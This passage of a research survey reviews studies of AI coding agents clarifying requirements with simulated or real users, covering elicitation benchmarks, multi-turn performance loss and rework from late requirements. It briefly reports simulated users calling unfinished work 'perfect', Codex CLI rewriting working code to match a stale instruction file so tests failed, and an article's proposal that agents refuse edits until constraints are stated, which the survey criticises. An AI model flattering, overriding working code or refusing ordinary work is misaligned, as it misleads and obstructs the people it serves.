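A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers often call agreement above 0.6 substantial. The simulated user had a kappa of 0.73 with the people in the recordings on whether to disclose a requirement at a given turn. It was more likely to hold back something the person had disclosed (a rate of 13%) than to disclose something the person had not (8%). The judge had a kappa of 0.72 with human experts on whether a question was relevant to a hidden requirement.

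These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. During the check, each question came with a label telling the simulated user whether it was relevant, so the simulated user only had to follow its instructions to answer relevant questions and politely decline the rest. The questions also came from a finished interview, so its answers couldn't change what the interviewer asked next. The "real users" in the recordings were probably playing a role too, since the numbers of interviews for each business, 15 and 18, match those in the LLMREI study.

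Better evidence comes from studies of other kinds of task. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (September 2025) described direct comparisons of simulated and real users as scarce, but several have appeared since. In the largest, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same 165 airline and retail requests to an AI customer service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models playing users made the agent look better than it was. They were more polite than real customers, gave more details up front and rarely got annoyed. Short messages made up 29% of those from people, but only 1% of those from GPT-4o.

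More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tried instructing a simulated user to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Results can also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulated user, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. They then recruited people in four countries. The agent succeeded with 39% of the American participants on tasks where it had succeeded with a simulated user 60% of the time, and with 31% on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user. Some of the gap between simulated and human results is regression to the mean, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs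 each, few enough for luck to have a large effect.

The simulated users also represented some people better than others. The agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real users by an average of about 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An interviewer tuned on simulated clients might therefore serve some real clients worse, and the benchmark wouldn't show it.

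*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study and the closest to commissioning software. It replayed 351 real sessions in which people had asked agents for things such as web apps, games and design assets. In one replay, the client wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. The simulated user called the results "perfect" both when an agent delivered the images and when another agent only wrote prompts for an image generator.

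In another session, the real user complained that an overlay for a video game was "just like not updating". The simulated user in the replay told the agent which line of code to fix. This kind of help makes an agent look more capable than it is. A simulated client who knows the code is also a poor test of an interviewer, because much of an interviewer's job is to turn vague complaints into requirements.

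Standard quality checks miss many faults in simulated users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work or dropping the client's constraints. None of four existing sets of checks caught more than six. Their own set caught all ten, though they designed it with such faults in mind.

A flawed simulated user may still be good enough to show which of two agents is better. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did, but only for maths tutoring and document writing. In the replays by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, the SimulatorArena method came closest to real users' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean the same order). The simulated user that behaved most like real users overall had a correlation of only 0.44.

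ReqElicitGym's simulated user has different faults from the chatty, helpful simulated users in these studies. It never volunteers anything, which makes the interviewer's job harder than with many real clients. But it never misunderstands a question, contradicts itself or loses patience, which makes the job easier. The elicitation rates could therefore be lower or higher than they would be with real clients.

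The ranking of the interviewers may be more reliable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The closest check of this kind for AI interviewers is a small trial in *From Chat to Interview*. Six students played the salon and ski resort clients with four of the interviewers and rated each one. Their effectiveness ratings put the interviewers in the same order as the elicitation rates in ReqElicitGym: OntoAgent first, then the prompt based on interviewer mistakes, then LLMREI's short and long prompts. This is encouraging, but the ratings were based on the students' impressions, and nobody counted how many requirements each interviewer uncovered.

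## Clarifying a client's order before building the software

ReqElicitGym and LLMREI both stop when the interview ends, so they can't show whether a better interview leads to better software. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) had coding agents question a simulated client and then build what the client had ordered. The two models tested both with and without questions completed 6% and 5% of the orders without asking any, and 49% and 39% after asking. That was still well short of the 75% and 71% they completed when given complete requirements.

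### From a freelance job to a benchmark task

The 100 tasks come from Upwork, a freelance marketplace that employs several of the researchers. Each job had paid at least US$4,000 in total. Li and colleagues began with 122 jobs and kept those they could reproduce on a local machine and check with acceptance tests, which ruled out most design work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each client's opening request and the recorded conversation with the freelancer, then listed the requirements, including some the client had only implied. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency. This produced 512 requirements, about five per task.

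The agent starts with the incomplete request and a folder of files, which may include a partly working starter project. None of the 512 requirements is met at the start.

1. The agent looks through the files and asks the client a question. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, plays the client and has the complete requirements. It answers what the agent asks, but if the agent asks for everything at once, it asks which part to discuss first.
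2. A supervisor, also GPT-5.6 Luna, checks the reply before the agent sees it. Of 4,418 replies, the supervisor sent back 561 at least once. Revision turned 46% of those from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong.
3. The agent asks another question or ends the exchange. There is no limit on the number of rounds, so the stopping rule is the agent's own judgement.
4. The researchers freeze the conversation, along with whatever the agent has learned from the files, and start two separate runs from that point.
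5. In one run, the agent builds the software with no further contact. It passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test.
6. In the other run, the agent answers a question about each requirement and can't change any files. A judge model gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for an incorrect one.

The runs have to be separate because a question can give away a requirement. In a fictional example from the paper, a client needs software that handles cancellations and refunds. If an agent planned to refund every cancellation, being asked which ones qualify would tell it that some don't. Asking after the software is finished wouldn't work either, since the agent might have learned something new while coding. Starting both runs from the frozen conversation means the agent has the same knowledge for both scores.

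### How nine models did

| Model | Tasks passed | Score on requirement questions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
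| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

Models that understood the requirements better generally delivered more working software, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two scores. Models with neighbouring scores are too close to rank. For example, the 95% confidence interval is 58% to 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 53% to 72% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra may also have had an advantage, because it identified the requirements in the original conversations and helped write the tests.

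The costs cover only the agent's own questions and coding. They are tiny next to a 4,000-dollar fee, but the comparison favors the agents because a freelancer has to deal with clients' real accounts and live systems, which the benchmark replaces with local stand-ins.

A single missed requirement fails the whole task. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the requirements. If its misses had fallen at random, it would have passed a typical task with five requirements about 54% of the time (0.885⁵). It actually passed 67%, so the misses were concentrated in certain tasks. In a real project, the client could point out a missing feature and have it fixed, which SWE-Clar doesn't allow.

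### What asking is worth

Li and colleagues ran the two cheapest models on the same 100 tasks under three conditions. The agent either asked no questions, questioned the client as usual, or received the complete requirements at the start.

| | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
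| GPT-5.6 Luna, requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

The share of the gap closed compares the improvement from asking with the largest improvement that information alone could bring:

share of gap closed = (after asking − no questions) / (complete requirements − no questions)

For GPT-5.6 Luna this is (49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43/69, or 62%. For GLM-5.3 Flash it is (39 − 5) / (71 − 5) = 34/66, or 52%.

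The result depends a good deal on whether we count whole tasks or individual requirements. For individual requirements, the same formula gives 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 76% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Asking questions recovers most of the missing requirements, but the few that remain are spread over enough tasks that many still fail.

Giving an agent the complete requirements at the start clearly works better than having it ask questions. But few clients could write such a specification, because GPT-6 Astra compiled it with hindsight from the whole conversation. The clients' opening requests, together with the files, were enough for at most 6% of tasks. The complete specification is therefore more useful as an upper limit than as a realistic alternative to asking.

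GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even when it had complete requirements. So of the 51 tasks it failed after asking questions, it failed roughly half because it lacked information and half because the software was hard to build.

### What the agents didn't find out

When the agents chose to end their conversations, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. These averages exclude unusually long and short conversations. The agents met far more of the requirements, because they could infer many details from partial answers and the files.

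SWE-Clar's instructions may be partly responsible. They tell the agent not to open with a generic questionnaire about the whole project, and the client won't provide the full specification on request. The instructions may discourage agents from using a checklist like the one that helped OntoAgent do well in ReqElicitGym.

The simulated client has the limits described in the previous section, and it never has to say that it doesn't know. Real organisations are messier. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a newer benchmark, SWE-CoWork, in which 26 simulated colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The best agents fully completed fewer than 8% of assignments.

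### Misunderstood or built wrongly

An agent can get a full answer from the client and still misunderstand it. If the client says that refunds follow approved cancellations, an agent might assume that the system approves every cancellation automatically, and build software that refunds everyone who cancels. When questions concerned requirements that the client had fully disclosed, the models answered 2.8% to 6.4% of them incorrectly and another 2.4% to 14.9% only partly.

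A partial answer is often harmless. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna explained the rules for filtering a list but left out what should happen when nothing matches. Its software correctly returned an empty list in that case.

When a model answered a question about a requirement correctly, its software passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when it answered incorrectly. The pass rate after incorrect answers is surprisingly high. Li and colleagues suggest that agents work out some of the required behavior while coding, which would partly explain it.

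The opposite failure, understanding a requirement but building it wrongly, occurred with 6.1% to 7.8% of all 512 requirements. In one task, the software had to report an error if it received malformed historical data, but return an empty result if the history was valid but empty. GPT-5.6 Luna explained this correctly, but its code began by converting its input into a list. This turned an empty dictionary, which is malformed input, into a valid empty list, so the software didn't report the error.

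Stronger models fail more often in this second way. GPT-6 Astra failed the tests for about 11% of requirements, and it correctly explained about two thirds of the requirements it failed. GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash correctly explained about one third of theirs. Better questions would therefore probably help the cheaper models more, while GPT-6 Astra would probably gain more from checking its work against the answers it already has. These shares are approximate because the explanations and the software came from separate runs.

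### Asking first or asking along the way

Li and colleagues let the same two models alternate between questions and coding, so that they could go back to the client whenever a problem came up. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also understood the requirements less well by the end.

Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later corrections. Alternatively, an agent that is free to code may start too early and never ask some of its questions. The result covers only the two weakest models in the table, and a stronger one might handle the interruptions better.

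Other research also supports asking early, at least about the purpose of a task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information at set points in an agent's run. On one set of tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the run raised the success rate from 0.40 to 0.78, but learning it after 70% made no difference. Details about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through the run.

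With real clients, however, an early cut-off can miss requirements. In the Upwork conversations where requirements emerged after the opening request, an average of 69% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came later, when an agent following SWE-Clar's rules might already have stopped taking in new requirements.

### Vague bug reports

Agents that repair existing software have an easier task, because they can find many of the answers in the code. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to reduce each of 500 real bug reports to a vague summary. Agents worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary plus up to three exchanges with a simulated user who had the full report.

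Asking raised success rates by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the success rate it had when given full reports. This measure is more generous than the share of the gap closed, because it also counts tasks the agent would have solved without asking. By the same measure, GPT-5.6 Luna reached 65% in SWE-Clar (49/75) and GLM-5.3 Flash reached 55% (39/71). The models and tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but it makes sense that a missing detail is easier to recover when there is working code to study.

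In that experiment, the prompt required the agents to ask questions. In a second one, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full report or a vague one and let them decide whether to ask. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the vague reports. A prompt that strongly encouraged questions cut this to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three prompts tested. These models are old now, but SWE-Clar doesn't show whether newer ones are better at deciding to ask, because it also tells its agents to ask.

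The Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code first and then ask only for information they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned roughly as much from about four questions per report as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. Some other models asked unproductive questions. For example, Llama 3.1 70B asked one user whether there were "any known workarounds", but the user had no information to give.

### Whole repositories

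*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which agents rebuild whole open-source projects from a short, vague request. It includes 480 projects in 12 programming languages. The agent can ask up to 16 questions of a simulated user, who replies only from prepared answers.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. SWE-Clar's 67% counts whole tasks, so the two figures aren't comparable. No model got more than 13 of the 480 projects completely right.

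Uncovering more requirements did not reliably lead to better software. GPT-5.5 uncovered 73.7% of the hidden requirements, against 69.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, but its software passed slightly fewer tests (37.2%). In experiments with one model on 50 smaller projects, raising the limit from 8 questions to 16 lifted the pass rate from 22.9% to 37.4%. With a limit of 24, the agent uncovered more requirements, but the pass rate slipped to 34.4%. A drop that small could be chance, but the questions beyond 16 clearly didn't help much.

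Peng and colleagues also gave agents every prepared answer at the start, so they had no need to ask questions. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original requirements document. The answers came as a list of separate questions and replies, which the agents apparently had trouble combining into a coherent plan.

In another experiment, the form of the information mattered more than the amount. Agents could always ask the user for examples of inputs and correct outputs. When Peng and colleagues put the same examples in the agent's folder as runnable files, the pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although the agent uncovered slightly fewer requirements by asking. With the files, the agent could run its software, see what was wrong and fix it. A coding agent should probably turn a client's answers into tests as it receives them. Li and colleagues recommend much the same after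 studying SWE-Clar's failures.

### Training a model to ask fewer questions

If extra questions add little, an agent should choose them carefully. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about vague bug reports. They wanted questions that would change the result and that the person reporting the bug could answer.

One study tested which information matters by removing different kinds of detail from bug reports and comparing how often an agent fixed the bug. Details of the error, such as the error message, appeared to matter most, followed by guidance on how to make the repair. The estimates are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

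They then trained CLARITI with a reward made up of four equal parts:

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer. Diversity penalises repeated questions about the same thing and questions that would suit almost any bug. Answerability is the share of questions that the full report answers, and relevance gives more credit for questions about the kinds of detail that seemed to matter most. The model has to reach a minimum score on each part before the next one counts. Otherwise it could score well on answerability by asking for facts already in the report.

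Running a coding agent for every set of questions would have cost too much, so the reward doesn't measure whether a question leads to a successful repair. Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked that afterwards on 250 vague reports.

| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None (full report) | 41.6% | 0 |

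CLARITI closed 75% of the gap, and GPT-5 closed 69%. The difference is three bugs, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. A version trained without the answerability part of the reward fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than without asking any questions.

One bug report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked whether the spaces were explicit characters or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing, which few people reporting a bug could work out. For another report, CLARITI asked no questions, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer.

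CLARITI asks all its questions in one round before coding begins, so it can't follow up on an unclear answer. Its criteria for which questions matter also come from bug reports. A client ordering new software has no error message to share, so someone would have to work out again which questions matter most for that kind of job.

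## The same requirements given at once or over several messages

The agents that Li and colleagues tested in SWE-Clar did better when they were given complete requirements than when they had to question the client, partly because their questions missed some requirements. The agents may also have handled the requirements they did learn less well because these came in pieces during a long conversation. To measure how much the conversation alone lowers performance, researchers give agents the same complete specification in one message and in several, then compare the results.

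### Splitting one instruction into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) reported an early experiment of this kind, known as Lost in Conversation, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 instructions into pieces. One was a school maths problem: Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. How long will it take? Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers "three hours" before the user mentions the melting has to correct that answer later.

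Across six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, the 15 models did 39% worse on average with split instructions. As a control, Laban and colleagues joined the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The models then kept 95.1% of their original performance, so nearly all the loss came from the conversation rather than the rewording. The split version even gave the models an advantage, because they often had several tries and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

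Spreading the requirements over several messages made the models much less consistent but only a little less able. Each model attempted each instruction ten times. Scores in good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, make assumptions about missing details, and then build on their own wrong answers. In a follow-up with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to make them less consistent.

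### A specification that emerges over sixty requests

Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, made the same comparison with long programming projects. They call the loss SLUMP, a loose acronym for "faithfulness loss under emergent specification", and define it as a simple difference:

SLUMP = faithfulness with a single-shot specification − faithfulness with an emergent specification

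Each task is to program the method from a machine-learning paper. Yan and colleagues drew 20 papers at random, ten each from the 2025 ICML and NeurIPS conferences.

1. A language model writes a full specification of the method and breaks it into components that a judge can check, such as an equation or a connection between two modules. The 20 papers have 371 components.
2. The model invents a history for the project, in 10 to 20 versions, which starts with a vague idea and ends with the published method.
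3. It turns this history into about 60 coding requests, none of which reveals the paper.
4. In the emergent condition, the agent works through the requests in order. In the single-shot control, the same agent gets the whole paper in one prompt.
5. A judge model searches the finished code for each component and scores it from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful). Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

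The average of these scores is the component score. Yan and colleagues also measure integration, the share of the functions and classes offered by separate modules that the final program actually uses. Their overall measure gives the two equal weight:

overall faithfulness = ½ × (component score / 4) + ½ × integration

| | Component score (0–4) | Integration (0–1) | Overall (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
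| Claude Code, about 60 requests | 2.72 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Claude Code, single-shot | 3.03 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Codex, about 60 requests | 3.24 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Codex, single-shot | 3.25 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Giving all the requirements at once produced better overall results on 16 of the 20 papers with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on 14 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the requirements came gradually, Claude Code implemented the components less faithfully, while Codex implemented them just as well but made less use of its earlier code.

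In one project, a model of large molecules, the user had made clear by the 40th request that each layer must update three sets of values, including the coordinates. The agent (Claude Code or Codex, not specified which) wrote a module that did this. When it later assembled the final program, it bypassed that module and left out the coordinate update. When the same agent received the full paper at the start, it kept all three updates. The agents' own tests didn't reliably catch such losses because they checked the code as written rather than the design the user had asked for.

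The requirements weren't exactly the same in both conditions. The requests spread over several messages stated only about two thirds of the components explicitly, and the agent had to infer most of the others, while the single-shot agent could look them up in the paper. Codex's component scores were nearly identical in both conditions, which suggests that the requests contained enough information, so Claude Code's lower score probably came from losing track of the design. Yan and colleagues link this to compaction, in which a coding tool condenses the older part of a long conversation into a summary.

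The loss on Codex is less worrying than the overall score makes it seem, because almost all of it comes from integration. When a project is built over several messages, some requests explore designs that later requests replace, so the project will contain more unused code. That makes the code harder to maintain, but the program may still do everything the user asked.

### When several requests work better than one

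Newer evidence suggests the opposite. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks in existing software projects. In one task, the user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later wants the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. The final requirements and tests were the same whether the requests came all at once or over several messages.

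| Tasks completed | Everything at the start | Several requests | Several requests, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| Average of 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

All 12 models did better with several requests, even when nobody reported their mistakes. Part of the reason may be that these agents got a new coding session with each request, while an agent with the full specification got only one. The later requests also revealed which features were missing or broken, because the evaluator left out anything that already worked. A fairer control would let the agent with the full specification return to its work as many times as the others.

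Extra turns can't be the whole explanation, since the agents in the SLUMP experiment had about 60 turns and did worse. The size of the steps may matter. Feng and colleagues divided each task into two to eight steps, each with a testable result. An agent may concentrate better on a few substantial steps than on 60 small ones, which give it many chances to lose track. Neither group varied the number of steps on the same project, so this is a guess.

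Even with few steps, agents damaged their earlier work, and 11.4% of the requirements that had already passed one check failed a later one. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents had trouble building on their own work. Their success rates were up to 20 percentage points higher when they made each change to a clean codebase that humans had checked than when they made a chain of changes on top of their own earlier code.

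### When the user changes their mind

Each message in Lost in Conversation's split instructions adds to the ones before, but real users also take things back. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested three kinds of change. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might reveal a new detail ("I am vegan"), revise an old one (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch tasks, from finding a restaurant to booking a table.

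To get reliable scores, Tack and colleagues started with questions from existing benchmarks and invented earlier turns that led up to them. The original question remained the end point, so the benchmark's answer key still applied. Each conversation had two changes of each kind. The cells below give accuracy with a single message, then with the evolving conversation.

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Bug fixing |
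|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 81% | 80% / 71% | 65% / 57% | 86% / 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 82% | 75% / 72% | 51% / 40% | 86% / 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97% / 80% | 75% / 68% | 55% / 52% | 86% / 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97% / 79% | 76% / 53% | 36% / 15% | 76% / 76% |

Three of the nine models fell to zero on bug fixing, but probably more because of the test than the models themselves. GPT-5.1, for example, used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching the code. Tack and colleagues doubled the limit for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which hit it more easily, and DeepSeek's score then didn't drop.

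In maths, late details alone lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 99% to 96%, revisions alone lowered it to 97%, and switching tasks lowered it to 87.5%. Models have improved at short problems since Lost in Conversation, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90% to 64% on problems from the same maths benchmark. But they haven't improved everywhere. In web research, late details alone lowered GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%.

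Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, separated the history of a request from the work an agent does along the way. Their agents read the entire conversation before they started, and always began with a fresh copy of the code. One of the five tasks concerned a program that looks up secrets such as passwords. It had to report an error if a required secret was missing, but return a default value or nothing if the secret was optional. The same final specification could come about in several ways:

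- **Direct:** one message states both rules.
- **Duplicate:** a later message repeats them.
- **Split:** the rules come in separate messages.
- **Override:** the user first asks for the old behavior, then replaces it with the two rules.
- **Cancellation:** the user adds a temporary request and later withdraws it.

Two more versions, one reworded and one with neutral padding, served as controls. Wu and colleagues ran each of seven models in two agent programs. The agents met the final specification 78.8% of the time with the direct version and 78.7% on average with the other four. A messy history therefore did little or no harm on average, at least when the agent read all of it first. This fits the idea that much of the harm in other experiments comes from answers and code that an agent produces too early.

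Wu and colleagues put more weight on the 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version and had valid results for all the others. In 35 of them, the agent failed with at least one other history. In one of these failures, it kept the old behavior for required secrets after the user had replaced it. But agents also vary from run to run, and one that passed 90% of the time whatever the history would fail at least one of four further runs 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Repeating the rules, which ought to be harmless, led to more failures than overriding or cancelling them, and this too looks like chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that runs vary randomly and don't claim to have found a cause.

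### Requirements that arrive after editing begins

In *Requirements After the First Edit* (September 2026), Jiang, Cheng and colleagues looked for the drawbacks of late requirements in real work. They analysed 3,553 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a collection of open-source developers' coding sessions, and replayed each agent's edits to reconstruct the code at every point. *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), an article for programmers, describes their methods and results.

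A late requirement is one that the user states after the agent has begun editing. Jiang and colleagues counted how many lines of the agent's code disappeared or changed in the five edits after each late requirement. They compared this with the count at up to three other points in the same session where a similar amount of code was in place but no new requirement had arisen. Using the same session rules out differences between users and projects, and matching the amount of code accounts for larger programs having more code to lose.

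After a late requirement, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines, compared with 29.4 at the matched points, a ratio of 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). About three quarters of the lost lines had survived at least three earlier edits, so the agents weren't just tidying up what they had recently written.

The estimate of "twice the rework" is less certain than it sounds. A stricter matching method lowered the ratio to 1.66, with an interval that just includes 1, or no difference. In a validation sample, only 40% of the lines counted as lost had actually been lost, because renamed files and reformatted code can look like deletions. A new requirement is also often a request to change something, so some of the deletions are what the user asked for.

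Jiang and colleagues ran controlled experiments with 25 tasks and two agents, giving a constraint either at the start or in a second round. In the second round, agents that had just received the constraint deleted or replaced 9.3 lines of code, compared with 0.1 for agents that had known it from the start. The final code passed almost as many tests when the constraint came late (92.9%) as when it came at the start (95.0%). One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, even changed fewer lines in total across both rounds when the constraint came late.

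Telling agents in advance that a constraint would follow made no clear difference to the amount of rework (estimated effect 0.16 lines, interval −0.56 to 1.06). This is perhaps unsurprising, because an agent can't prepare for a constraint without knowing what it is about.

### Whether anyone could have written the full message

SLUMP and Lost in Conversation support putting everything in one message for someone who already knows all the requirements, such as a developer who wants an exact copy of an existing program in another language. They don't cover people who are still working out what they want, because every experiment that splits up a specification starts with a finished one. The single-shot agents in the SLUMP experiment, for example, received a published paper. The scientists who wrote it could not have sent that message on the first day of their research, because they hadn't yet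 worked out the method.

Requirements also emerge during ordinary software projects. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examines real projects in which developers returned to the same task in later sessions. In 33 of 40 later sessions, the developer substantively changed the requirements. More than a quarter of the roles that the researchers assigned to these sessions involved modifying or replacing an earlier requirement. A more careful first message would have prevented these changes only if the developer had already known what the requirement should be.

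Feng and colleagues checked how far an agent could have anticipated the later requests in their own tasks. Of 147 groups of later requirements, 42 followed a direction that earlier requests supported. Another 85 depended on new information from the user or on something nobody could have discovered earlier in the exchange.

Among the late requirements in the real coding sessions whose trigger they could identify, Jiang and colleagues traced 82% to the user's preferences and only 16% to seeing the agent's work. *The 2× Rework Tax* draws the more optimistic conclusion that users could almost always have stated these preferences at the start, and recommends that agents refuse to edit any file until the user has stated the constraints. The classification doesn't support such a strict rule, because a transcript shows when a user stated a preference but seldom when they formed it. Someone who asks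 for a narrower sidebar after an hour may have wanted it from the beginning, or may have just noticed that the page looks cramped.

Almost half of the late requirements narrowed something the agent was already building. An agent could reasonably ask about likely constraints before it starts, such as which parts of the program must not change. If the user doesn't know, the controlled experiment suggests that the agent can often go ahead anyway, since a late constraint led to about nine lines of rework and very little loss of correctness. A late constraint that affected the whole design, such as a requirement that an app work offline, would be more disruptive.

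### Restating the specification before work begins

When requirements arrive in pieces, the agent can gather them into one current specification and work from that. Laban and colleagues tested two simple versions of this. In one, the user restated all the requirements in a final message. In the other, the user repeated all the requirements so far in each message. The scores are averages over four kinds of task.

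| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces joined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces spread over several messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Spread out, then all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Spread out, with a restatement in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating the requirements at the end recovered about half of the loss. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the full list of requirements opened a new conversation, but only 76.6 when much the same list came at the end of an existing one. The model's earlier wrong answers were still in that conversation and probably misled it. An agent should therefore summarise the requirements before it builds, and preferably start a fresh session that includes the summary but not its abandoned attempts.

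Restating also helped a newer model, GPT-5.5, which got 65% of database queries right when the user switched tasks. When Tack and colleagues restated the user's current request in full at every turn, accuracy rose to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached when the request came in a single message. Reminding the model to reread the conversation helped less. The restatements came from the experimenters' record of what the user wanted, so they contained no mistakes. An agent that writes its own summary may leave out a requirement or keep one that the user has withdrawn, so it makes sense to show the user the summary before acting on it.

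Yan and colleagues built ProjectGuard, a system that has to write its own record. After each request, it extracts the design decisions the user has accepted and stores them in files outside the conversation. If a decision changes, it edits the old entry instead of adding a contradictory one. It also lists the project's files and functions directly from the code. Before the next request, it gives the agent a brief on which decisions apply and which modules to reuse. If the conversation is getting too long for the work ahead, ProjectGuard starts a new session with the brief.

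On Claude Code, ProjectGuard raised the average component score from 2.72 to 3.00, close to the single-shot score of 3.03:

share of the loss recovered = (3.000 − 2.718) / (3.031 − 2.718) = 90%

ProjectGuard raised the number of fully faithful components from 118 to 181 out of 371, but the benefit varied widely. The median paper recovered only 35% of its loss, and results for three papers got worse. On Codex, which had almost no loss in component scores to recover, ProjectGuard mainly helped the agent reuse its earlier code. Yan and colleagues didn't test the parts of the system separately, so the list of functions or the fresh sessions may have helped more than the record of decisions.

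Wu and colleagues propose a stricter record, a ledger that marks each requirement as active, superseded or cancelled. The agent would plan its work only from the active requirements. They haven't tested it, but it addresses a weakness of ordinary summaries, which can keep an old rule alongside the one that replaced it.

Any written record, including the specification files many coding tools now use, can also become outdated as the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which a project's instruction file contradicted its existing code. Claude Code and Codex CLI nearly always followed the file. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those runs the project's original tests then failed. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that matched the existing code from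 about 4% to 91%, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting working code.

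## Specification documents that an agent drafts and people revise

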